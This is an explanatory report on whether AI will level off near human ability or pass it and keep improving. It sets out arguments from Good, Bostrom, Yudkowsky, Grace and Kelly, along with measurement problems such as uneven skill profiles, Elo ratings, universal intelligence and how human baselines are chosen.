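# Whether AI will match human ability or pass it and keep improving

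## The two views and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) has long outperformed people at single tasks such as arithmetic and chess. Many of the largest AI organisations now hope to build, within about a decade, a system with the full range of human mental skills. Writers disagree about what will happen once AI reaches human ability. Those who hold the *matching view* expect it to stay roughly comparable with people for so long that what matters is how it deals with them as a near-equal. Those who hold the *crossing view* see no natural stopping point at human ability and expect AI to pass it and keep improving, slowly or fast.

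In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and they vary even more for *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all such tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted by the computer scientist Yorick Wilks in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), sets the bar at the best individual human minds. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar, requiring a system more capable than large organisations of humans. By that standard, an AI that outperformed every living physicist individually could still fall short, because a big laboratory can do the same.

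### The case for each view

The most persuasive argument for the matching view starts from how fast the work of solving a hard problem grows with the problem's size. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives an example from the early decades of AI. A program with one inference rule and five axioms that searches for proofs by trying every combination has to check 3,125 candidates to cover all five-line proofs, and about 8.9 × 10^34 to cover all fifty-line proofs. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could search proofs only about four lines longer.

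Bostrom tells this as history, and adds that programs can escape the explosion by exploiting the structure of a problem. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that a similar obstacle might appear at higher levels of ability. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) quotes him as saying that AI research "could one day face a kind of wall" of exponentially growing complexity, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours and are not superintelligent. If he was right, computers might end up as smart as people but with quicker access to much more knowledge, and by then people might have that access too. Bengio offered this as an informed guess, and it holds only if the wall exists and human brains are already close to it. The whale example shows only that brain size alone doesn't produce intelligence.

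The crossing view draws on the thought that much of what limits a human brain is a fact about bodies. The mathematician I. J. Good considered why people are not much cleverer than they are. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that very large brains might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as very large businesses do. He found other explanations more acceptable: neurons may be as small as they can be without too much noise, and heads about as large as they can be before their owners become top-heavy. A machine has no neck to strain. Good also guessed at costs. Going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby would multiply the expense many times over, but going on from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage. (How much of the scale of ability lies between an ordinary person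 and a Newton later became a dispute between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher Katja Grace.)

In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch found "no discernible principle" that would rule out an AI more intelligent than any person alive. He also argued that because governments and companies compete, their engineers will keep making machines that outperform the opposition. Some people in the field, though, never wanted to go further than human ability. Wilks recalls that Seymour Papert, an early AI researcher, spoke of a "superhuman-human fallacy" and held that ordinary human activity was the interesting and demanding thing to model. Papert's preference could guide one laboratory, but it gives no reason to expect its rivals to stop. Still, the lack of a known barrier is only weak evidence that surpassing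 human ability will be easy.

### A tax office after the program catches up

If the matching view is right, when a program first does a small-town tax adviser's job about as well as she does, it becomes her colleague, and each catches some of the other's errors. The town spends decades arguing about who signs the return and who pays when it is wrong. Contracts, professional exams and other arrangements people have for dealing with one another carry over with modest changes.

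If the crossing view is right, the program keeps improving after that year. Later it finds lawful savings that no adviser would have found, for reasons she can only partly follow. Her checking stops helping and eventually introduces mistakes. The town's problem changes from sharing work with an equal to working out how anyone can tell whether advice is good when the best human adviser could not have produced it.

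A slow enough crossing fits the definitions of both views, so it matters how long "some time later" is. The adviser would see the change in mid-career if it came after two years, but if it took forty, she would retire having known the program only as a near-equal. The matching view would then have described her whole working life correctly, even though the crossing view was right about the machine.

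### Three questions inside one dispute

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow when three questions are kept separate. The *ceiling question* is whether progress stops near human level. Genewein and colleagues ask at the start of their report whether progress will "soon plateau near human level intelligence". The *duration question* is how long AI stays within the range of human ability. The *evenness question* is whether AI passes through that range in all skills at the same time.

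Someone who is sure that AI has no ceiling at human ability can still expect it to stay near that level for a long time. *What is superintelligence?* (2016) describes an imagined case in which machines start out as smart as rats in 2020 and gain two points a year on a scale like IQ. They reach the level of the least able people in 2050, of average people in 2070 and of Einstein in 2120. By 2190 they score 340, as far above Einstein as he was above the least able people. Nothing stops their progress, yet for fifty years after they reach the average, some people remain smarter than they are. During that time, people and machines can work together "as equals" and build institutions for cooperation. If the machines gained twenty points a year instead, that period would last five years, leaving little time to draft legislation.

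The claim that human ability is nothing special implies neither rate. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used it in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) to argue against expecting a sudden take-off. If human intelligence is just one stretch of a spectrum running from cockroach through mouse to human, he argued, there is no reason to treat it as a tipping point for runaway growth. He also asked which human a machine would have to exceed to reach that point, since people differ in intelligence.

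To explain how fast AI improves, Genewein and colleagues start with *effective compute*, the computing power available to AI after allowing for better algorithms. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give roughly a tenfold rise each year. But nobody knows how ability responds to that rise. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, AI advances one step a year and progress looks like the slow scenario. If ability grows in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially. AI that speeds up AI research could make growth faster still, until shortages or other frictions slow it. In all of these cases AI passes human ability, unless its progress happens to level off near the human level.

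The phrase "human level" is ambiguous because a system's abilities can be uneven. Our tax program might know the tax code better than any human adviser but fail to notice that a client is hiding a divorce. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes a machine at least as good as people at every skill from one that is merely competitive with them, being far better at some skills and lacking others. It warns that the second sense is hard to define, since companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, and by that standard a microscope might count as superhuman. A system with an *uneven profile*, which many writers call "jagged", may reach human level at different times in different skills, so the question of how long AI stays near our level needs a separate answer for each skill. AI Impacts also asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour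 for ten billion dollars a year is human-level. We would learn something from such a machine about what machines can do, but it would be too expensive to replace the tax adviser.

### What Turing, Good and Bostrom wrote

According to Bostrom, the pioneers of AI mostly believed that human-level machines would arrive soon and did not consider what would follow. Alan Turing was an exception. In a BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". People would feel humbled, he said, as they would if the pig or the rat superseded them. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Wilks's lecture quotes the passage without that timescale, which makes Turing sound more urgent than he was.

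Turing argued that a digital computer can imitate any machine of a very wide class, given a suitable program and enough storage, and that imitating a more complicated brain takes a larger computer but not a more complicated one. This argument does not set a limit at the human brain. Turing conceded that nobody yet knew how to write the program.

In 1962, Good described what machines would be like if they stayed below the ceiling. They would be "fantastically useful" for finding information, and would translate and write poetry at great speed, though most of it would be uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists, and guessed that the breakthrough would come in 1978. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains his best-known argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass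 all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The argument starts from a machine already far above everyone and leaves open how long AI might take to get there from the level of an ordinary person, though people often cite it as a reason to expect AI to stay at human level only briefly.

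Bostrom uses the image of a train to describe that gap. In the 2014 book he writes that the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station", and that it is likely to "swoosh right by". People tend to drop these hedges when they repeat the image, and Bostrom did so himself in a later talk, where the train "doesn't stop". The Future of Life Institute quotes that talk in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are*. A commenter in an online *Superintelligence reading group* complained that the book gives little justification near the sentence, though it takes up the topic in its fourth chapter.

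Bostrom gave more of his reasoning in an earlier article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), which described a "temptation to stop the analysis" at human level and predicted that the period of rough equality "will likely be brief". If computer speed doubles every two years, then fourteen years after AI reaches human level, machines will think more than a hundred times faster than people. Wilks doubts that speed helps much. He holds that AI has improved through better theories and algorithms and through greater capacity, and that faster processing has not by itself produced better thinking. Bostrom is much more confident that machines will pass us than he is about when. He conceded in the 2000 article that returns to AI research might diminish once the easy gains are gone, and his 2014 book, as Brundage notes, does not exclude a slow take-off.

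### Measuring a crossing

The *human range* on a task runs from the performance of a human beginner to that of the best human on record. The *crossing time* is how long AI takes to go from the bottom of that range to above the top. It is seventy years in the two-points-a-year scenario, with the least able people as the bottom and Einstein as the top. A *human baseline* is the human test score that researchers compare with an AI's score. It may come from hurried volunteers, working professionals or a champion. A program that beats a baseline set by average people may still be in the middle of the human range.

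Many tests have a top mark, so they cannot show how far a system has gone beyond full marks. Competitive games avoid this difficulty with the *Elo rating*, a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. For player A with rating Ra against player B with rating Rb, the expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb - Ra)/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal ratings give E = 0.5. Suppose A leads by 676 points. The exponent is -676/400, or -1.69, and 10 to that power is about 0.02, so E is 1/1.02, or about 0.98. Over a hundred games A should collect about 98 points.

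Only the difference between two ratings matters, and every further 400 points multiplies the higher-rated player's odds by ten. The scale can therefore track a program from beginner's strength to well past the world champion. It does not measure *headroom*, the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, because ratings compare players with one another and not with perfect play.

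Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions. Conceptual arguments can show that AI need not stop at human level, but not when anything will happen. The records of programs for games and perception are evidence about ceiling and duration, since they show whether ability kept rising past the best people and how long it took to pass them. They are little help on evenness because most of these programs had one skill. Judging evenness requires comparing general-purpose models with people on many tasks. Studies of people working with machines, including chess partnerships, help date the point at which the human partner stops adding anything. Training experiments test one proposed ceiling, that a system cannot exceed the people it learns from. Forecasts are mainly about duration, and most of them concern a stretch of progress that no general-purpose system has yet completed.

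## Why the first AI with every human skill would exceed humans in most of them

In a short post called *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), Katja Grace argued that "human-level" is a misleading name. If an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, they will reach human level at different times. By the time the last skill does, the earlier ones will have kept improving, perhaps for years. So the first AI with every human skill will be far better than people at many of them. Grace gave the example of arithmetic, at which a human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people.

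An AI first matches humans at every skill when its worst skill reaches human level. By then, its other skills are at or above that level. It would be no better than humans at any skill only if all its skills reached human level together, which would be unlikely, or if something held the early skills there while the others caught up. A ceiling at human ability would do that, so the argument is only as strong as the case against such a ceiling.

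### Four skills in the tax office

Suppose the human adviser scores 100 in each of four skills, and the tax program's score in each doubles every two years. Its lowest score is now 60. That score will reach 100 after 2 × log2(100/60) years, or about 1.5 years, and in that time all four scores will grow by a factor of 1.67.

| Skill | Level today | Reaches 100 | Level when all four have reached 100 |
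|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the tax code | 400 | 4 years ago | 667 |
| Preparing returns | 200 | 2 years ago | 333 |
| Explaining the result | 120 | 6 months ago | 200 |
| Noticing what a client leaves out | 60 | in 1.5 years | 100 |

The program catches up with the adviser in the first skill about five and a half years before it catches up in the last. Between those points, each is better than the other in at least one skill. By the end, the program is ahead in three of the four skills, by factors of between two and nearly seven.

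Those factors are meaningful only on a ratio scale, where 400 is four times as much of something as 100. Few tests provide one. A pupil who gets 80% in an exam hasn't shown twice the ability of one who gets 40%, and on the Elo scale only the differences between ratings are meaningful. If we can only rank performances, we can't justify the figure of 667, but we can still say that the program is ahead in three skills.

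The example also assumes that every skill grows at the same rate, which keeps the profile's shape fixed. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives some indirect support for this. It estimated eight abilities for a set of AI systems and found profiles of broadly the same shape at different overall levels. The estimates were on a logarithmic scale, so profiles of the same shape have the same ratios between abilities. But the paper compared different systems, and the gaps between one system's skills might still widen or narrow over time.

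Developers could also make the profile more even by working on the weakest skill. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models training as dividing a fixed amount of effort among capabilities. It proves that favouring one can harm the others, unless they share enough structure to improve together. In the extreme case, all the effort goes to the weakest skill and the other three stop improving. The finished program then scores 400, 200, 120 and 100, still ahead of the adviser in three skills. The argument requires only that the early skills don't decline.

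The gap is wider if the last skill improves slowly or stalls. If the weakest skill doubles every four years while the others keep their pace, it reaches 100 in about three years, when the others are near 1,111, 556 and 333. If it stays at 60 for six years and then resumes its old pace, the others are at about 5,333, 2,667 and 1,600 by the time it reaches 100.

If the program is permanently stuck, it never gains every human skill. However well it knows the code, it always needs someone to notice the hidden divorce. This outcome most favours the view that AI will match human ability, because the adviser and the program could depend on each other for decades, though they still wouldn't be equals in the usual sense. One commenter on the online post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* suggested that AI might reach superintelligence through systems that are always plainly worse than people in some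 respects and better in others.

An AGI has to match a typical person only at *most* cognitive tasks, so the tax program qualifies today even though its fourth skill is still at 60. Even by that standard, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks", because current models already are.

### Human level at what price

Grace distinguished a machine that reproduces human mental abilities at any cost from one that does so for the price of a human, a distinction people often miss. The first could exist years before the second, and she thought it should be much less exciting economically.

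According to AI Impacts, the any-cost meaning is the relevant one for asking how people will react to such a machine, or whether it might use illicit means to acquire resources. The human-cost meaning matters for jobs, economic growth, and whether ordinary AI development could build up into an intelligence explosion. It is hard to say how long the gap between the two will last. AI Impacts noted that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests a short gap, but it also noted that an early system might be very slow as well as expensive.

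Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. As a rough estimate, a machine that costs $10 billion a year would take a little over eight years at that rate to fall to $100,000 a year. If skills kept doubling every two years, the most expensive machines would have improved about eighteenfold by then. When a machine equal to a person became affordable, those who could pay more would therefore already have far better ones.

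### Kelly's objection

Grace's argument treats skills as things one can list and score. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected to the next step, adding them up. He wrote that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He asked readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, and no person can match that, but we don't conclude that squirrels are smarter than we are.

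He made two further claims that, if they are right, weaken the crossing view more. The first is that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. The second is that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. After two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat us at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

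One reply is that we don't need a total score, because we can ask whether a system is better at every task people care about, taking the tasks one at a time. The economics paper *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) calls an AI "supercompetent" when it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. This requires ranking competence within each domain, but not weighing one domain against another. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine has the same form. If a system passed such a test, "smarter than humans" would have a clear meaning, and Kelly's example of squirrels would be irrelevant.

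The words "people care about" are essential, however. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if every computable task counts, no agent is at least as good as another on every task and better on some. For any two agents that behave differently, their proof constructs a task that, after the agents' first different choice, gives one the maximum reward forever and the other nothing, however capable it is. In the tax office, this could be a game that rewards answering exactly as one particular adviser would. She would beat any machine at it, but nobody would care about the result.

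So someone has to decide which skills go on the list, and some cases are awkward. AI Impacts asks whether AI has matched hairdressers if it replaces them all by giving slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. It also doubts that a few diners' preference for human waiters should count against a machine. The expert surveys it describes leave out aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury.

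Even when people agree on the list of skills, a single skill that is slow to improve can keep an AI from passing the test. If human level is 100, a program that scores 667, 333, 200 and 99 on four skills fails, although its owner would hardly notice the difference between 99 and 100.

Kelly's forecast about single machines looks weaker than his point about scales. Combining a crane with a sprinter is hard, but a program can pass a chess position to a chess engine and a sum to a calculator. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* similarly argues that an AI could reasonably be made of several AIs, since different parts of the brain do different jobs. The engineer's trade-off is real for a fixed budget, as the model of training effort shows, but budgets for AI have been growing quickly.

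### An attempt at a single scale

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, tried to supply the common scale that Kelly says is missing. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned that into a formula. An agent acts, and its environment sends back an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which wins half the time. Any task they consider can take this form, and the total reward in each environment is at most 1. The score of an agent π is

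Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward stays within that limit. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

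Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, scores very low on this measure because chess is a complicated environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked scores higher. That ranking is reasonable for a measure of generality, but it is far from what most people mean by smart.

The measure has a more serious gap when it comes to human level, because nobody knows where a person would fall on it. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure how they would do in complex ones. Much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether our score might be unimpressive compared with that of some learning algorithms. No one can settle this by calculation, since no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011),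 in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on a version that could serve as a practical test.

The scale is also less objective than it looks, because the length of a program depends on which universal computer runs it, and changing that reference machine can change the order of the agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines when the reference machine is simple. Leike and Hutter showed that if any reference machine is allowed, then for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it very nearly the top score. They regard such machines as unnatural but report that attempts to single out a natural one have failed.

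Others object to the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet the simpler ones almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

Kelly is therefore right about scales, at least so far. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) makes his point more carefully. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and argues that any reduction of it to one linear quantity is arbitrary. That definition is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score only loosely, to support the idea of a continuum that extends past human ability, and they accept that a real system may be further along it in some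 abilities than in others.

### Who the human is

The tax office example assumed that the adviser scored 100. In real comparisons, someone has to choose which human to compare the AI with, and Fletcher and Khan (2026) note in *Pathways to AGI* that the main companies' definitions of AGI don't specify whether the AI must match the best person, an average one or one picked at random. This choice affects when an AI reaches human level. If the human score were 150 instead of 100, the program's weakest skill would need about 2.6 years to reach it, and its skill at explaining results would be below human level today.

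Test designers make this choice in very different ways. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning in AI, describes how three tests of games and visual puzzles got their human scores. Two more examples come from *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in experimental research, and *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build other AI agents.

| Test | People | Conditions | What counts as the human result |
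|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public, ten per game | First attempt, no instructions, at most 30 minutes a game | Upper-median number of actions among those who finished the level |
| AI GameStore | 106 online recruits | Customised game interface | Median score |
| BabyVision | 16 adults, all with degrees | All 388 questions | Accuracy |
| *TasteVal* | 24 researchers, at least two per task | 4–16 hours of paid reading first; AI writes the code | Best attempt |
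| *AppSci-Bench* | Two people per task | Soft four-hour limit; AI assistant allowed | Each attempt separately |

An AI that matched the human result on all five would have met five different standards. ARC-AGI-3 excludes people who failed a level from that level's baseline, so "human" there means a person who succeeded. *TasteVal* uses the best of two or more specialists, a much higher standard than the median online recruit. *AppSci-Bench* let people use Claude Opus 4.8, the same AI model that powered the agent they were compared with. The stronger human attempt beat the agent on most tasks, but that comparison measures what a person adds to the model rather than unaided human ability.

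Some comparisons of AI with people assume the human score instead of measuring it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares the two on several tests, and for office tasks and household robotics it sets the human score at 100% because people routinely do such things. For office tasks, that figure may be too high.

Small samples add uncertainty that reports often omit. If individual scores on a test typically vary by 15 percentage points around the average, the average of 16 people is uncertain by about 8 points either way, so an AI that beats it by five points may not have beaten the average person. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to state how many people they tested, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. It also calls for developers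 to explain why if they have no human baseline.

### Scales based on the world population

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to replace the ad hoc human with everyone alive. They start from 18 existing scales of what a question demands, covering things like attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, each with written rules for levels from 0 to 5 and above. They want a level to mean the same thing on every scale, namely how rare success is. If a fraction p of the world's people would get a question right, its level is

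L = −log_B(p)

so that with a base B of 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3.

No one has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers estimated p. They collected questions with known human success rates from school assessments (PISA and TIMSS), an open reasoning test (ICAR), a British health study and a set of questions first used to test AI reliability. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, then adjusted each rate to the world population. For example, 19% of the 15-year-olds in PISA had correctly worked out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace. The model estimated what share of all living people would manage it, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting and health. For each scale, the researchers kept the questions on which that scale's demand was the highest and fitted a line from the written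 levels to the estimated difficulty, using the line's slope to get the base.

The original scales assumed a base of about 10 for every dimension. The fitted bases range from about 32 for volume, which reflects how long a task takes a competent person, to 1.3 for spatial reasoning, with attention at 17, knowledge at 5 and comprehension at 1.6. One step up in volume therefore makes success 32 times rarer, while a step up in comprehension makes it only 1.6 times rarer. A system at level 4 on both scales has done something far more unusual in volume than in comprehension, but a profile drawn from the raw levels would hide that difference. With the scales aligned, Romero and colleagues find that current AI stands higher in knowledge, relative to people, than in other dimensions.

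The numbers are only as reliable as the adjustment, and the evidence for the adjustment is mixed. The researchers tested it by giving the models a subgroup's results and asking them to estimate the whole sample's. On ICAR the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true rates was between 0.5 and 0.7. The countries' own rates, with no adjustment, had an average correlation of about 0.83, so the models seem to have made the estimates less accurate. For a group of countries including Singapore, Finland and Egypt, the correlation fell to almost zero. These checks also only cover the step from part of a sample to the whole sample, and nobody can yet check the step from a whole sample to humanity.

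Using the whole world population as the reference also lowers the standard, because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues point this out themselves, and answer that the reference only sets the units of the scale, on which you can then place any group, including experts.

A limit at the other end of the scale is harder to remove. With about eight billion people alive and a base of 10, a task that only one person in the world can do sits at roughly level 9.9, and above that there are no human successes to count. Such a scale could show that the tax program knows the tax code better than anyone living, but we couldn't tell from the population data whether it was slightly better or seven times better.

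## How wide the range of human ability is

Ranking a program against everyone alive shows how many people it beats, but not how much work it takes to move a program from the bottom of the human range to the top. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it would take very little. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) describes the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. He drew a different scale that puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end, with the last two side by side and a long stretch above them.

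Yudkowsky's main premise is that all human brains share one design. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are "engine tweaks". Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter on AI and global risk, gave a genetic argument for this. Suppose a mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene. Only one person in 1,024 then has all ten, so a gene that is useless without the other nine gives its carriers almost no advantage. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only from parts that nearly everyone already has. Robins, for example, may vary in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings. Yudkowsky compared the differences measured by intelligence tests to height differences of a few millimetres among giants.

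Yudkowsky's other premise, from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), is that evolution, which can't plan ahead, got from Australopithecus to modern humans in about five million years, with only a fourfold increase in brain size. He saw no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before, as might be expected if intelligence became steeply harder to improve. He admitted that this is hard to quantify, and he thought that selection for intelligence had probably grown stronger over the period, which could have hidden a rise in difficulty. The premise makes a limit just above human ability less likely, but because it concerns the distance from ape to human, it is only indirect evidence about the distance from one human to another.

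The 2008 essay doesn't say how long AI would take to cross the range of human ability. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander spelled out the inference that it could be very short. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, he wrote, then for all we know it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

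When Yudkowsky showed his line to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter in 2006, Hofstadter replied that Einstein "should be way off on the right". The line has no units, so measurement could not settle their disagreement. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes how well a mind performs from how hard it is to build a machine that performs as well. Two brains can have almost identical designs but perform very differently. A forecast of how long AI will take to cross the human range depends on the difficulty of building such machines, and neither the similarity of brains nor the difference in their performance measures that directly.

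### Grace's case for a wide range

Katja Grace's reply starts with how widely human performance varies. On most tasks, according to AI Impacts, it ranges from near-total failure, as with someone in a coma, to world champion, and there seem to be people at every level in between. Even among those good enough to enter a field, the differences can be large. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group. In one round of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. The best runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

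These figures are weaker evidence about intelligence than they look. If a piece of research takes six steps, a person who is 50% better at each step produces about eleven times as much (1.5^6). Someone who scores zero on the Putnam found the questions too hard, but may still know a lot of mathematics. AI Impacts concedes that it's unclear how common such gaps are, and how much of them comes from general ability rather than learning, motivation or a mix of unrelated skills.

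Grace also relied on the history of chess and Go, in which machines took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best.

### Rocket cars and harmful mutations

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) gives a separate and better answer to the argument from similar brains. Grace imagines a yard of similar-looking rocket cars, some of which can do a few hundred miles an hour while others barely move. An enthusiast building her own car sees how little the slow ones differ from the fast ones, and wrongly concludes that once hers reaches two miles an hour it will soon be going very fast. A slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank. It already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car, so an afternoon of tinkering will make it fast. The enthusiast's car has none of that design work, and Grace estimates that she has roughly two centuries of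 work left.

The smartest people may have the same brain design as everyone else, but with fewer faults. Grace gives the more extreme example of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI passed the ability of a dead person long ago, but nobody took this as a sign that it would soon pass living people.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky's ten-gene argument. Grace can agree that everyone has the same machinery and still deny that an engineer can infer from the similarity how hard the machinery is to build or improve.

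Many brains would work imperfectly because people carry harmful mutations. Each generation brings new ones and natural selection removes old ones, so the number people carry settles where the two rates balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each child has on average one new mutation that slightly impairs thinking, and that selection removes 1% of such mutations per generation. The balance comes at about 100 per person, because 1% of 100 is one. If the mutations are distributed randomly and independently, about 95% of people will carry between 80 and 120, and those with fewer will tend to think better. In this model, how much better depends on how much harm the average mutation does, not on how hard it is to design an improved brain.

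This also weakens some of Grace's evidence. If people would vary widely whether minds were easy or hard to improve, then the wide human range is no reason to expect AI to cross it slowly, just as the similarity of human brains is no reason to expect a fast crossing. AI Impacts accepts this. It argues that you can often make a machine worse by breaking a random part, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it.

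Grace allowed that the range of human ability would still be informative if the harm done by a single mutation were correlated with the difficulty of designing a slightly smarter human. Knowing what causes the variation would also help. For example, if people became much smarter just by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest that making machines larger would also make them much smarter.

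### Alexander's attempts to have it both ways

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and then Grace's record of AI taking decades to cross the human range, so he looked for a theory that would make sense of both. Mutations alone didn't satisfy him. He thought they might explain why people differ, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

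His next idea was that brains aren't built for chess. If a girl's powerful computer were locked to run only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks, she could build a calculator out of blocks, but it would manage only a couple of operations a second however fast the computer was. Perhaps a poor chess player's brain works in the same roundabout way, while a master's uses more of its real power. The wide range in chess ability would then have little to do with how much minds differ. Alexander's own counterexample was driving. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them, yet driving programs in 2017 seemed to him to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

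Alexander then considered whether a program's strengths and weaknesses might average out somewhere inside the human range. He thought uneven skills were real but found it surprising that the average should land there so often. One of his readers had a good answer to a similar puzzle, which was that people stage contests with computers only where both sides have a chance. Nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets or political glad-handing, because one side would easily win. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls an uneven mixture of skills "strange intelligence", but it rejects single scales of intelligence, so it gives us little reason to care where the average falls.

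He thought the data best fitted the theory that Yudkowsky's line is wrong and humans are vastly more intelligent than other animals. On an imaginary "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Even the village idiot is far cleverer than a chimpanzee, but most of the scale lies within the human range.

How long AI would spend within the human range still depends on how its score grows. Two projects could both reach mouse level after two and a half years and chimpanzee level after five, even if one gains four points a year and the other doubles its score every two and a half years.

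| Level | Score | Steady gain: years from start | Doubling: years from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chimpanzee | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Village idiot | 50 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Average person | 100 | 25 | 10.8 |
| Einstein | 200 | 50 | 13.3 |

The two projects' scores are indistinguishable at chimpanzee level, but the steady project takes 37.5 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein, while the doubling project takes five.

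Alexander had some weak evidence for his scale. In a sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged over 450 cubic centimetres, from 1,050 to 1,500, and the smallest was at least 550 larger than a chimpanzee's. He called these gaps about the same. He also tried a measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (five points against two). Alexander didn't know which comparison to use, and a line without units has the same problem.

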